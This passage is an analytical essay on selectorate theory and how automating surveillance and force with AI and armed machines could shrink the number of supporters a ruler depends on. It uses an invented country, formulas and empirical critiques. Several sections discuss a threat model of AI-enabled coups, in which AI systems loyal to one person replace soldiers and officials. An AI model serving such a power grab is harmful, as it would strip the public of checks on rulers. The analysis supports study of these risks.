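# Selectorate theory and the number of loyal people a ruler needs when coercion is automated

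## What does a ruler need other people for?

Selectorate theory explains how leaders keep power. It attributes much of what governments do, from the taxes they set to the foreign aid they accept, to how many supporters a leader has to keep and how many other people could replace those supporters. Political scientists developed it for rulers who had to act through human soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom could refuse an order or change sides. Software and armed machines can now do some of that work, which raises the question of how small a ruler's loyal group could become.

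The observation that nobody rules alone is much older than selectorate theory. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the mid-sixteenth century, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie argued that four or five people keep a tyrant in place, six hundred profit under them, six thousand under those, and so on until millions have a stake in the tyranny. Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to lead his guards by opinion, meaning their belief that his rule was rightful or did them good.

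In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) lists people a dictator needs but cannot trust: censors, propagandists, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats. Rulers also need people to grow food and pay taxes. But those who do the coercing are in the same position as Hume's guards. The ruler uses them to deal with everybody else, so he has little to use against them except one another.

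### Four kinds of coercive work

A coercive apparatus consists of the people and machines that watch a population, decide whom to act against, use or threaten force, and maintain the equipment.

A ruler needs people to watch the population, such as a caretaker who notes down who visits a flat or an officer who monitors camera feeds. Other people judge what the watchers report. An official who reads that a schoolteacher has passed round a banned article decides whether to close the file, call the teacher in for a talk, or order an arrest. If the official orders an arrest, two policemen take the teacher away and a guard locks the cell. The ruler also needs people to maintain the equipment, which is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary technical work. They replace broken cameras, service the vans, and restore the database of files after a crash.

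Engineers who study automation use a similar division. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that machines can take over four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Watching matches the start of this sequence, judging the middle and force the end. Maintenance is not part of the sequence because the machines themselves create that work. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing them, and can place new coordination demands on a human operator.

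The division matters because each kind of work gives the worker a different way to fail the ruler. The caretaker can leave out a name, and the official can delay the file. The policemen can arrive an hour late, after someone has phoned the flat with a warning. A technician can take a week over a repair that needs a morning. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa describes officials who delay orders, leak information and refuse to cooperate as a long-standing protection for democracy. She expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root them out unless democracies build new legal safeguards.

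A ruler could therefore automate one kind of work completely and still depend on people for the next. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance alone does not secure a regime, because the henchmen who enforce the ruler's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. For example, a perfect list of dissidents is of limited use to a ruler whose police refuse to arrest them.

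### Supporters, staff, informants and subjects

Discussions of dictatorship often run together four groups of people who stand in quite different relations to the ruler.

The smallest group is the winning coalition, the supporters whose backing the leader must keep to stay in power. In selectorate theory, they are drawn from a larger pool, the selectorate, which contains everyone who has some part in choosing or sustaining the leader and could be taken into the coalition. The next group is the staff of the apparatus, who do the four kinds of work for a wage; their number is the headcount. Informants are usually not staff. They have jobs and neighbours of their own and pass on what they hear for money or favours, out of conviction, or because somebody has leverage over them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on them heavily. The last group is the population that complies. Most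 of its members neither actively support the ruler nor work for the police, but they show their papers when an officer asks and stay at home during a curfew.

Some people belong to more than one group. The head of the secret police is on the staff and in the coalition, while a banker who finances the regime may be in the coalition without ever directing the police.

Corvia, an invented country, has 20 million inhabitants and a president who intends to stay in office. Its security apparatus employs 100,000 people: 60,000 ordinary police, 25,000 troops for internal security, 10,000 secret police, and 5,000 clerks and technicians. That is one employee for every 200 inhabitants, which is enough only because most Corvians comply most of the time.

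Hardly any of the 100,000 could bring the president down alone. If a constable in a provincial town resigns, the regime has to do some paperwork and spend a few weeks training a replacement. If a whole police station refuses to break up a march, the neighbouring district sends its own officers. The lower ranks could topple the president by refusing together, but tens of thousands would have to do it within the same few days, and none of them knows what the others will do.

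In Corvia, 260 people can send troops to the palace, keep other troops in barracks, or cut the president off from both, without the support of the rest of the apparatus. They are 40 generals and secret-police chiefs, 200 officers in the palace guard and the two brigades nearest the capital, and 20 people who run the military radio network and the payroll. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers.

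The president needs only enough of the 260 on his side to stop the others. Suppose that takes 150, and he also needs 50 people outside the apparatus, including bankers, party bosses and provincial governors. His winning coalition is then 200 people in a country of 20 million. La Boétie's pyramid has the same shape, with a handful of people at the top and many below who live off the arrangement but cannot end it.

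The number of indispensable people is separate from these counts. An indispensable person is someone whose refusal would disable the apparatus and whom the ruler cannot quickly replace. The president needs 200 supporters, but most of them have a deputy who would gladly take the job. Corvia might have ten indispensable people. One could be a general whom the palace guard follows out of personal devotion, and four others might be the only engineers who understand how the radio network encrypts its traffic. The president may never have heard the engineers' names, and may not realize that he had to keep them content until they stop work.

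Suppose cameras and software take over the work of 40,000 police officers on patrol in Corvia. The headcount falls by two fifths, but all of the 260 keep their posts and still expect what they were promised. The number of indispensable people may even rise if only six specialists can keep the camera system running. Suppose instead that the president replaces the 800 men of the palace guard with armed machines that obey only him. The headcount falls by less than one per cent, but he has eliminated the posts of the guard's officers, who were among the people most likely to remove him.

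The number of jobs a government automates is therefore a poor guide to how much its ruler still depends on other people. Gunitsky reports that Russia's minister for digital development told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Either government could meet its target and leave its ruler as dependent as before on the same generals and security chiefs.

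### Degrees of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition covers both a filing program and an armed drone. The difference between them is most of what matters here, so it helps to think of automation as a matter of degree.

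At the lowest level of automation, software sorts through a million messages and passes two hundred to an officer, who reads them and decides what to do. At the next level, the software also recommends an action, such as arresting a particular schoolteacher, and the officer approves or declines. At a higher level, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a checkpoint gate locks when it recognises a face, and a supervisor has half a minute to release it. At the highest level, the machine picks out a person and acts with no one watching.

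Armed forces have argued longest over how to define the upper end of automation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once somebody has activated it. The definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

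Other usage differs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates full autonomy with a "human out of the loop", contrasts it with a "human on the loop" who supervises, and says that international forums have no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the sub-categories. The American wording is also under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

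The American definitions classify weapons mainly by what the human operator does, and much less by how sophisticated the machine is. The same approach is useful to a ruler worried about disobedience, even outside weapons, because the degree of automation determines what a person has to do to refuse. If an officer must approve each arrest, one who is tired, frightened or quietly sympathetic can prevent it by doing nothing. If the machine acts unless somebody overrides it, the officer has to press a button to refuse, and the system probably keeps a record of who pressed it. The second system needs just as many officers, but refusing is harder and more dangerous. If there is no operator at all, the chance to refuse passes to the people who set the machine's instructions, supply its parts or repair it.

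### Three quantities that can move separately

Automating part of the work of coercion can affect how many people do that work, how many people the ruler cannot do without, and what the ruler must give them. Corvia shows that the first two can move in opposite directions. What the ruler must give, which includes pay, houses, business licences, protection from prosecution and a say in decisions, need not follow either number. A ruler may have to give more to ten people who know that the regime cannot run without them than to two hundred who know that they are dispensable.

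Rulers can also use machines to control subordinates more closely without replacing them. Gunitsky, writing about an article he published with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, distinguishes between using AI to monitor subordinates and using it to substitute for them. His example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records across more than 150 official databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. An official watched this way keeps the job but has less room to steal or stall, so the ruler gets more obedience for the same reward. But officials resisted the system, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019, which shows the limit of the method.

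Writers on this question disagree most about how many people a ruler would still need. Forethought's report argues that advanced AI could bring the number close to zero. Today even dictators rely on others for military force, administration and economic output. AI systems that answer to one person could in principle take over all three, and the ruler could then discard even the allies who had helped in the coup. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Gunitsky expects rulers to depend on fewer people, with a few engineers whose work the ruler cannot check replacing a large staff. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, are more sceptical and deny that even artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI, holds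 out the promise of a truly post-human bureaucracy.

Part of this dispute is about a premise in Hume's essay. Hume wrote that one man's bodily force can reach only a small way, and that any power he has beyond that rests on his subjects' own opinion or on what they presume others think. Forethought describes a world in which this premise fails, because machines can carry one person's force as far as they can travel without depending on anyone's opinion. If Gunitsky is right about the engineers, the premise still holds, but the ruler depends on the opinion of far fewer people than Hume had in mind.

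## How does selectorate theory work, and how well is it supported?

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The book contains a mathematical model, in which a leader and a challenger bid for the same supporters, and many statistical tests. The model clearly explains why a ruler who needs fewer supporters can keep more of a country's money. The tests are much less convincing, and they provide little evidence about coalitions as small as the one in Corvia.

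### Groups, goods and money

Selectorate theory divides a country's population into nested groups. N is the number of residents, S is the size of the selectorate, and W is the size of the winning coalition. The ratio W/S is the coalition's share of the selectorate, the pool from which a leader can recruit, and most of what follows depends on it.

Some organisations have rules that define the selectorate. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the transcript of a talk about the theory, mentions shareholders in a company, citizens in a democracy and the royal family in Saudi Arabia. In many dictatorships, nobody could list the selectorate's members. For Corvia, suppose 20,000 people could plausibly serve in a president's coalition: army and police officers above a certain rank, senior officials, party functionaries and the heads of large firms. The president needs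 200 of them, so W/S is 0.01.

Leaders in the model care first about staying in office, and then about having as much money as possible left over to spend as they please. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, call this money discretionary resources. To stay in office, leaders provide public goods, such as roads, schools and a free press, which benefit everybody. They also hand out private goods, such as a villa or an import licence, which go only to members of the coalition.

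A leader pays for a road once, however many people drive on it, but has to buy a separate villa for each supporter. If g is the quantity of public goods, p is their price, W is the number of supporters and z is the quantity of private goods each supporter receives, the total bill is pg + Wz. A leader who needs 200 supporters can afford a villa for each, but one who needs five million votes can't, and gets more support for the same money by building roads and hospitals. The theory explains why democracies provide more public goods than dictatorships without assuming that democratic leaders are better people.

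The ruler's spending cannot exceed the government's revenue. Much of that revenue comes from taxes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that public goods raise tax revenue because healthy and well-informed people produce more. Other revenue, such as oil income, requires little work from the population.

### How a challenger bids for supporters

The model runs in periods, which can represent years. In each period, the leader names a coalition and announces its rewards. A challenger announces rewards for a rival coalition of the same size, which must include at least one of the leader's current supporters. If even one member of the leader's coalition defects to the challenger, the challenger takes office.

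The challenger first offers to spend the entire budget on the new coalition and its supporters' public goods. An incumbent who had to match that offer every year would keep nothing. But the challenger cannot make a believable promise about later years, because after the takeover the new leader will also want to keep some of the money and will be free to choose a different, permanent coalition.

In selectorate theory, leaders are assumed to have personal preferences, called affinities, among people who could serve them equally well. Everyone knows whom the incumbent prefers, because those people are already in the coalition, but nobody knows whom the challenger prefers until after the takeover. A defector therefore has the same chance of a permanent place in the new coalition as anyone else in the selectorate, which is W/S, or one in a hundred in Corvia. A general who helps a challenger take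 power can expect one very good year, after which he will almost certainly lose everything he had under the old president.

This risk produces the loyalty norm, the attachment of supporters to the incumbent. The norm grows stronger as W/S falls, because a defector is then less likely to have a place in the successor's coalition. It does not depend on affection for the leader, so the 200 Corvians may all detest their president and still have good reason to keep him.

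The full condition for the leader's survival needs one more symbol. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a reward of 1 that will arrive next year. If v(g) is the value of the public goods to a supporter and u(z) is the value of the private goods, a supporter who stays receives, over the whole future,

(v(g) + u(z)) / (1 − δ).

A supporter who defects receives the challenger's opening offer this year and, from next year on, rewards worth

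(δ / (1 − δ)) × (v(g) + (W/S) × u(z)).

The leader survives if supporters gain at least as much by staying as by defecting. Public goods, v(g), keep their full value for supporters in later years whether they stay or defect, since a general who has lost his place can still drive on the roads. He can lose only the private goods. A leader who rewards supporters mainly with public goods therefore gets less loyalty from them and has to spend more of the budget to keep them.

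### A simplified version with private goods only

The authors' model reduces to a single formula if we leave out public goods and assume that each extra crown (Corvia's currency) is worth as much to a supporter as the one before. This simplified version is useful for seeing how the model's parts fit together. R now stands for the government's total annual revenue.

A supporter who stays loyal receives z every year, which is worth

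z / (1 − δ).

A supporter who defects receives an equal share of the whole budget this year and a W/S chance of z in each later year:

R/W + (δ / (1 − δ)) × (W/S) × z.

The leader wants to pay as little as possible, and so pays just enough to make the two amounts equal. Solving for Wz/R, the share of revenue that goes to the coalition, gives

Wz/R = (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

In Corvia, for example, revenue is 1 billion crowns a year and the discount factor is 0.9. The challenger can offer each of 200 supporters 5 million crowns in the first year. If the president pays each supporter z crowns a year, staying loyal is worth 10z, while defecting is worth the 5 million plus a chance of later pay worth only 0.09z. To make loyalty worth as much as defection, he has to pay each supporter about 505,000 crowns a year, roughly a tenth of the challenger's opening offer. The coalition costs him about 101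 million crowns a year, and he keeps the other 899 million.

The same calculation for other coalition sizes, with the selectorate fixed at 20,000, gives these results:

| Winning coalition (W) | W/S | Share of revenue spent on the coalition | Pay per supporter (crowns a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 100% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 18.2% | 18,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 11.0% | 55,000 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 10.1% | 505,000 |
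| 20 | 0.001 | 10.0% | 5,005,000 |

If everyone in the selectorate is also in the coalition, a defector is certain of a place under the next leader, so the incumbent has no advantage and must spend all revenue. Halving the coalition from there cuts total spending by more than four fifths. Shrinking it further saves much less, because spending approaches a floor of 1 − δ, or 10 per cent of revenue. The floor exists because a challenger can offer the entire budget for one year, however poor a defector's later prospects are, and the incumbent's payments must be worth at least that much in the long run.

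A president who cut his coalition from 200 people to 20 would therefore save about 800,000 crowns out of a billion, and each of the remaining 20 would receive about ten times as much as before. Nearly all the financial benefit of a small coalition comes from making it small relative to the selectorate, and the Corvian president's coalition already is. If the pool of possible replacements also shrank, as it might if the supporters were specialised engineers, W/S would rise, and so would the total amount the president had to pay them.

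The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.5, which describes supporters who doubt that they or the regime will last, the floor is half of revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also assume that each additional unit of private goods is worth less than the last, by taking the square root of z as its value. In the simplified version, this squares the share of revenue needed, so the president of Corvia could keep his coalition by spending about 1 per cent. A general who gets little extra pleasure from the fifth million is much less tempted by a single year of 5 million crowns. The general pattern holds under these changes, but the 10 per cent figure is not an estimate for a real country.

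### Purges and the size supporters prefer

As the coalition shrinks, pay per supporter in the table first falls and then rises. In the simplified version, it is lowest when W/S is 1/(2δ), or about 0.56. Until the coalition reaches that size, shrinking it mainly strengthens the loyalty norm, so the leader can pay each supporter less. After that, the leader is dividing a nearly fixed sum among fewer people, so each gets more.

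Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find a similar curve in the full model, where members of a large coalition also benefit from public goods. Members of a small coalition would gain from shrinking it further if they kept their own places. But if the president of Corvia announced a cut from 200 supporters to 20 without naming names, each supporter would have one chance in ten of earning ten times as much. Their expected pay would be no higher, and the losers might lose more than their pay. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that supporters will usually oppose a purge they see coming, so a leader has to carry it out before they can react.

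Their example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he called the government's leading figures to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one by one. Guards escorted them from the room, and 22 were later executed. As the men still in their seats realised they had survived, they began to cheer. Saddam had the meeting filmed and distributed the video.

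*Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that extends selectorate theory, finds that a coup is more likely when a leader's coalition is near the size at which its members are worst off. This size is small or intermediate. The prediction is about the structure of a regime and does not identify which supporter has the troops to carry out a coup.

### Supporters who cannot trust the incumbent

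In the original model, an incumbent's supporters keep their places for as long as the incumbent stays in power. Saddam's meeting shows how unrealistic that can be. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) changes this assumption and compares two extreme cases. In one, supporters are certain of their places under the incumbent but not under the challenger. In the other, they are equally uncertain about both.

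If supporters are as uncertain about the incumbent's promises as the challenger's, they discount both equally, and the incumbent loses the advantage that made loyalty cheap. The incumbent then has to match the challenger's best offer, which leaves no discretionary resources. The simplified formula gives the same answer. If a loyal supporter has only a W/S chance of being paid in later years, those years are worth the same whether the supporter stays or defects, so they cancel out. The leader then has to pay each supporter R/W now, which uses up the whole budget.

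Most rulers fall between these extremes, as Zeilberger acknowledges. Time in office always reveals something about whom a leader favours, and no supporter of an autocrat can be completely safe. The simplified version can show how much the middle ground matters. Let q be a loyal supporter's chance of being on the payroll in any later year. The share of revenue the leader must spend becomes

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δ(q − W/S)).

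In Corvia, with W/S at 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the president has to spend 11 per cent of revenue if q is 0.9, 18 per cent if q is 0.5 and 55 per cent if q is 0.1. On these numbers, a leader can be quite treacherous before it becomes expensive, because the required spending rises steeply only when a supporter's prospects under the incumbent are nearly as poor as they would be under a stranger.

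Zeilberger also concludes that repression can make supporters more expensive to keep, because they see what happens to people who fall out of favour and expect the same to happen to them. Supporters may also tolerate purges, or even stir up instability in their own ranks, since those who survive can demand more. Both effects fade as the coalition grows. The model's historical fit is mixed. It predicts that leaders with frightened supporters will provide more public goods as well as more private ones, but Zeilberger admits that Stalin and Idi Amin look like counterexamples.

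A ruler known to be replacing people with machines would create the same kind of doubt. If palace guard officers expect drones to replace them within two years, a promise of ten years' pay is worth little to them, and a challenger who can pay them a large sum immediately looks more attractive.

### Measuring W and S

Testing the theory requires values of W and S for many countries over many years. No government publishes these values, so *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) estimates them from general features of political institutions, using mainly Polity, a dataset that codes how countries choose their rulers.

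Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, describe how to estimate W and S. A country receives one point if its regime is not military and another if its chief executive came to office by some means other than inheritance or a rigged, unopposed election. It receives a third if recruitment to the office is sufficiently open, and a fourth if it has a competitive party system. Dividing the total by four gives W, which can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The estimate of S, which can take only three values, comes from a code for how the country selects its legislature.

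These measures are so coarse that they produce impossible results. The winning coalition (W) is by definition part of the selectorate (S), yet Bormann and colleagues found that W exceeded S in 1,513 of 12,459 observations, about 12 per cent. W/S could not be calculated where S was zero, so the book adjusts the formula, but about 2,000 observations still had a ratio above 1.

The index also doesn't measure how many people a ruler needs. If Corvia's president replaced 180 of his 200 supporters with machines but left formal institutions unchanged, the country's score for W would stay the same.

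Using these measures, the authors found support for nearly all of the model's predictions. Countries with larger coalitions spent more on health and education, had higher literacy and life expectancy, and grew faster. Leaders lasted longest where the coalition was small and the selectorate was large. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats on average.

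### The dispute over democracy

One objection is that W may predict literacy and life expectancy because it is really measuring democracy, since a country with a competitive party system and an open contest for the top job is a democracy. Democracy could improve people's lives through many channels besides coalition size. To address this, the book includes a measure of democracy in its regressions, and it reports that W still had strong effects, often stronger than those of democracy itself.

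Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that Bueno de Mesquita's team had not really controlled for democracy. The team had first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score. In the main regression, they then replaced the score with the residuals, the part that W and S failed to predict.

The residuals are uncorrelated with W by construction. The regression therefore attributes everything that W and democracy have in common to W, and the coefficient on W is the same as if democracy were left out. Clarke and Stone demonstrated this with data on government spending. The coefficient was 7.76 in a regression on W alone and remained exactly 7.76 when they added the democracy residuals.

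The choice of procedure mattered a lot because W and democracy had a correlation of about 0.8. When Clarke and Stone reran the book's fuller regression on government spending with the actual democracy and income variables, the coefficient on W went from +2.32 to −4.47. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated from the book's two central empirical chapters, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant with the opposite sign. The original procedure had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For example, the estimated effect on life expectancy had been more than four times too large.

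A few results held up or grew stronger, including those for trade and the number of doctors. Clarke and Stone also acknowledged that the theory might be correct and the data at fault. But when they tried a different measure of W/S, only 2 results supported the theory, while 17 were insignificant and 10 went against it.

Part of the disagreement is about how coalition size and democracy are related. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors told Clarke and Stone in private correspondence that they regarded democracy as a consequence of coalition size. On that view, their original coefficients could be a reasonable estimate of the total effect of a large coalition, including the effects of the competitive elections and free press that come with it. But those coefficients could not show that coalition size matters more than the rest of democracy, which was the book's boldest claim.

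The theory's originators replied the same year. According to Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, they admitted that the original tests were mis-specified and presented new ones that, they said, corrected the errors and supported the theory. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the new tests could not fix the measurement of W and S. Their scepticism seems right, because a better regression cannot separate coalition size from democracy if the measure of coalition size consists largely of democratic institutions.

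Clarke and Stone also note in a footnote that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data. This problem matters more for Corvia than the sign of any one coefficient. The loyalty norm depends on W/S, which has a separate role in the model from W, the size of the coalition. With a correlation that high, the tests could not show whether supporters stayed loyal because they feared exclusion or whether something else about small coalitions explained the results.

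### How the theory fares among autocracies

Much of the evidence comes from comparing democracies with dictatorships. A ruler deciding whether to replace a palace guard with machines already has a small coalition, so the more relevant test is how well the theory explains differences among dictatorships.

Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson reviewed that question in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) and called the theory "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule". Besides the flaws in measurement, they objected that the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify in countries that have no formal rules for changing their leader or ignore the rules they have. They also argued that the 2003 version makes more restrictive assumptions than earlier uses of the selectorate idea.

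In an earlier chapter, Gallagher and Hanson describe cases that those assumptions rule out. The theory predicts that communist regimes should resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses the population and does little for its welfare. Narrow elites also rule China and Vietnam, but they have combined repression with rapid growth and large reductions in poverty. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore also grew quickly under narrow elites. Gallagher and Hanson doubt that so many fast-growing economies in one region are just outliers.

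They trace the failure partly to the model's treatment of public goods. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the threat of revolution to the model in 2008, they grouped schools and hospitals with freedom of speech and assembly as public goods. A leader in the model chooses a single quantity of public goods, so more schooling always comes with more freedom to organise. China's leaders, however, have built schools while restricting that freedom. Better surveillance would make this combination easier to sustain, because the police could identify organisers without keeping the whole population ignorant or immobile.

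Gallagher and Hanson also object that every member of the selectorate in the model wants the same things, so the size of the coalition matters but its membership doesn't. In practice, two presidents with the same W could run very different countries, depending on who supports them. A president's 200 supporters will demand ports, electricity and literate workers if they own factories, but may be content with a pipeline and some guards if they own oil concessions.

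### Newer measures of the coalition

Since the dispute in 2008, several researchers have tried to measure coalitions more directly. Bormann and colleagues use data on ethnic groups, defining the selectorate as everyone outside the groups that suffer political discrimination and the winning coalition as the combined population of all ethnic groups with representatives in the executive. This gives a continuous measure in which W cannot exceed S, but it counts every member of a represented group as a supporter. If the president of Corvia came from a group of 12 million and appointed ministers only from it, the measure would put W at 60 per cent of the population, even though very few of those 12 million could do anything to remove him.

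Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who helped develop the theory, also built a new measure of coalition size from indicators compiled by V-Dem, a large project that uses country experts to code political institutions (*A new indicator of coalition size*, 2022). They compared it with eight standard measures of regime type to see which best accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally did better, including among nondemocracies alone.

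This is the best evidence for the theory since the 2008 dispute, and it answers part of the complaint that W merely separates democracies from dictatorships. But it only compares how well different indicators fit the data. An indicator can fit well because it combines useful information about institutions, even if it doesn't measure how many people a ruler needs or show that they stay loyal for the reason the model gives.

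For *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed about 1,000 country experts. Their dataset covers roughly 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. For each regime, the experts identified the groups whose withdrawal of support would substantially increase its chance of losing power, and rated the combined size of those groups on a five-point scale. Coalition size varied widely among autocracies, and formal institutions explained only part of the variation. The researchers conclude that inferring coalition size from institutions, as the 2003 book did, introduces considerable error.

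Rwanda in 1980 shows why a direct question helps. In a different dataset, an estimated 62 per cent of the population belonged to the bloc behind President Habyarimana. But the experts consulted by Knutsen and colleagues rated his regime's support coalition well below the world median in size, because a much smaller group, including party elites and military officers, was actually keeping it in power. Selectorate theory is concerned with the power to remove a ruler, which is different from the ruler's popularity.

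Results from these data count against the idea that small coalitions are safest. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises a study which found that regimes with larger and more diverse support coalitions last longer, and that this also holds among autocracies. For an otherwise average regime, the predicted chance of collapse in a given year falls from about 10 per cent with one supporting social group to less than 4 per cent with ten or more.

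This does not refute selectorate theory, because the study measured the survival of regimes and the theory is about leaders. Britain can replace a prime minister without changing its regime. In many dictatorships, though, the regime falls when the ruler does, so the conflict between the two findings is harder to explain.

The conflict is smaller in the detailed results, where larger coalitions lowered the risk of a popular uprising but had no clear effect on the risk of a coup. Kiflemariam and Knutsen still warn that narrow coalitions leave a regime more exposed to coups, but their own estimates for coalition size do not support this. If broad coalitions mainly protect against uprisings, a ruler who could suppress uprisings with machines would have less reason to maintain one.

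### What the model leaves out

The 2003 book defines the winning coalition as a group whose support "endows the leadership with political power" over everybody else. The model has no account of how support produces that power. Once the leader has W supporters, the rest of the country obeys without anyone having to patrol streets or guard prisoners.

The budget shows this most clearly. It covers public goods and rewards to the coalition, but not wages for the 100,000 people in Corvia's security apparatus. In the 2008 version, a leader represses people by withholding freedom of assembly and of the press. These freedoms count as public goods that the leader has to pay for, so repression saves money in the model, although a real government has to pay people to carry it out.

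Applying the model to automated coercion therefore requires expressing the machines' effects as changes in the model's existing quantities. Suppose that replacing Corvia's 40,000 patrol officers with cameras saves 100 million crowns a year and leaves W unchanged. A challenger who took over the state would inherit the cameras too, and could promise the same 100 million to potential defectors. At a discount factor of 0.9, the president would have to pass on about 10 million of the savings to his 200 supporters to keep them loyal. Replacing the palace guard, by contrast, could reduce W.

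The model also treats all supporters as equal. Each receives the same reward, and any one of them can bring down the leader by defecting, yet the leader can easily replace each with another member of the selectorate. A general whom the guard follows out of personal devotion counts as much as a provincial governor. An engineer who alone understands the military radio network counts only if he belongs to the coalition, and even then the leader could replace him with someone who lacks that knowledge.

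The model also assumes that defection always succeeds. Once a supporter accepts a challenger's offer, the leader loses power. Real plotters have to find one another in secret, move troops past other troops who may not join them, and risk execution if they fail. These dangers let a leader keep supporters for less than the formula implies, but a commander whose soldiers are already inside the palace can demand far more than an equal share.

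## Why can guards and soldiers bring down the ruler they protect?

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk losing to rebels or a foreign enemy. Corvia's palace guard has only 800 men, but they are armed and already inside the palace.

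Guards can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing. Gunitsky points out that the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, got rid of Nero by abandoning him for a rival. In the second century it auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups still caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

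### Rival forces and trusted families

Coup-proofing means the measures a regime takes to prevent a military coup. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied these measures in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. By his count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad carried out the last one and was still in power 29 years later, when Quinlivan wrote.

All three regimes built a second army to balance the regular one. It had to be near the capital, bypass the defence ministry and report to the ruler, and have weapons heavy enough to fight any regular unit that moved on the palace, but it did not have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army on the borders and placed much of its National Guard between the army and the capital. In 1980 Saddam Hussein sent Iraq's Republican Guard, then a single large brigade, to help capture the Iranian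 city of Khorramshahr, but one of its units soon returned to Baghdad to protect the regime. The regimes also ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

A second army can carry out a coup too, so rulers fill it with people who would lose a lot if the regime fell. Saddam recruited from his home town of Tikrit and married two of his daughters to important officials. In Syria, officers from several minorities helped one another gain power, then purged their former partners until the Alawites, Asad's religious community, held nearly all the main posts.

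A ruler who recruits soldiers only from a trusted group is limited by the group's size. Alawites made up about 12 per cent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. That is a lot of police for a peaceful country, but Britain needed about 20 per 1,000 during the conflict in Northern Ireland. Saddam's tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, far too small to supply a force of that size. A ruler who needs a large army therefore has to arm people outside the trusted group. Machines could relax this limit, because even a single family might be able to operate an army of them.

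Some rulers have hired foreign troops, who have no local following and no relatives among the people they may have to suppress. The Byzantine emperors, for example, hired the Varangian Guard. Gunitsky cites Abu Dhabi, whose crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

Coup-proofing may be less effective than Asad's long rule suggests. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk of a coup high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best method depends on who is plotting, because senior commanders and lower-ranking combat officers have different opportunities. Dividing the top generals against one another, for example, may not prevent a coup led by a colonel.

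### When a dangerous enemy keeps the army loyal

In the usual account of the dilemma, a serious threat makes a coup more likely because the ruler has to strengthen the army to meet it. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this account leaves out what happens after a coup, when the general who took power has to defeat the same rebels or foreign army.

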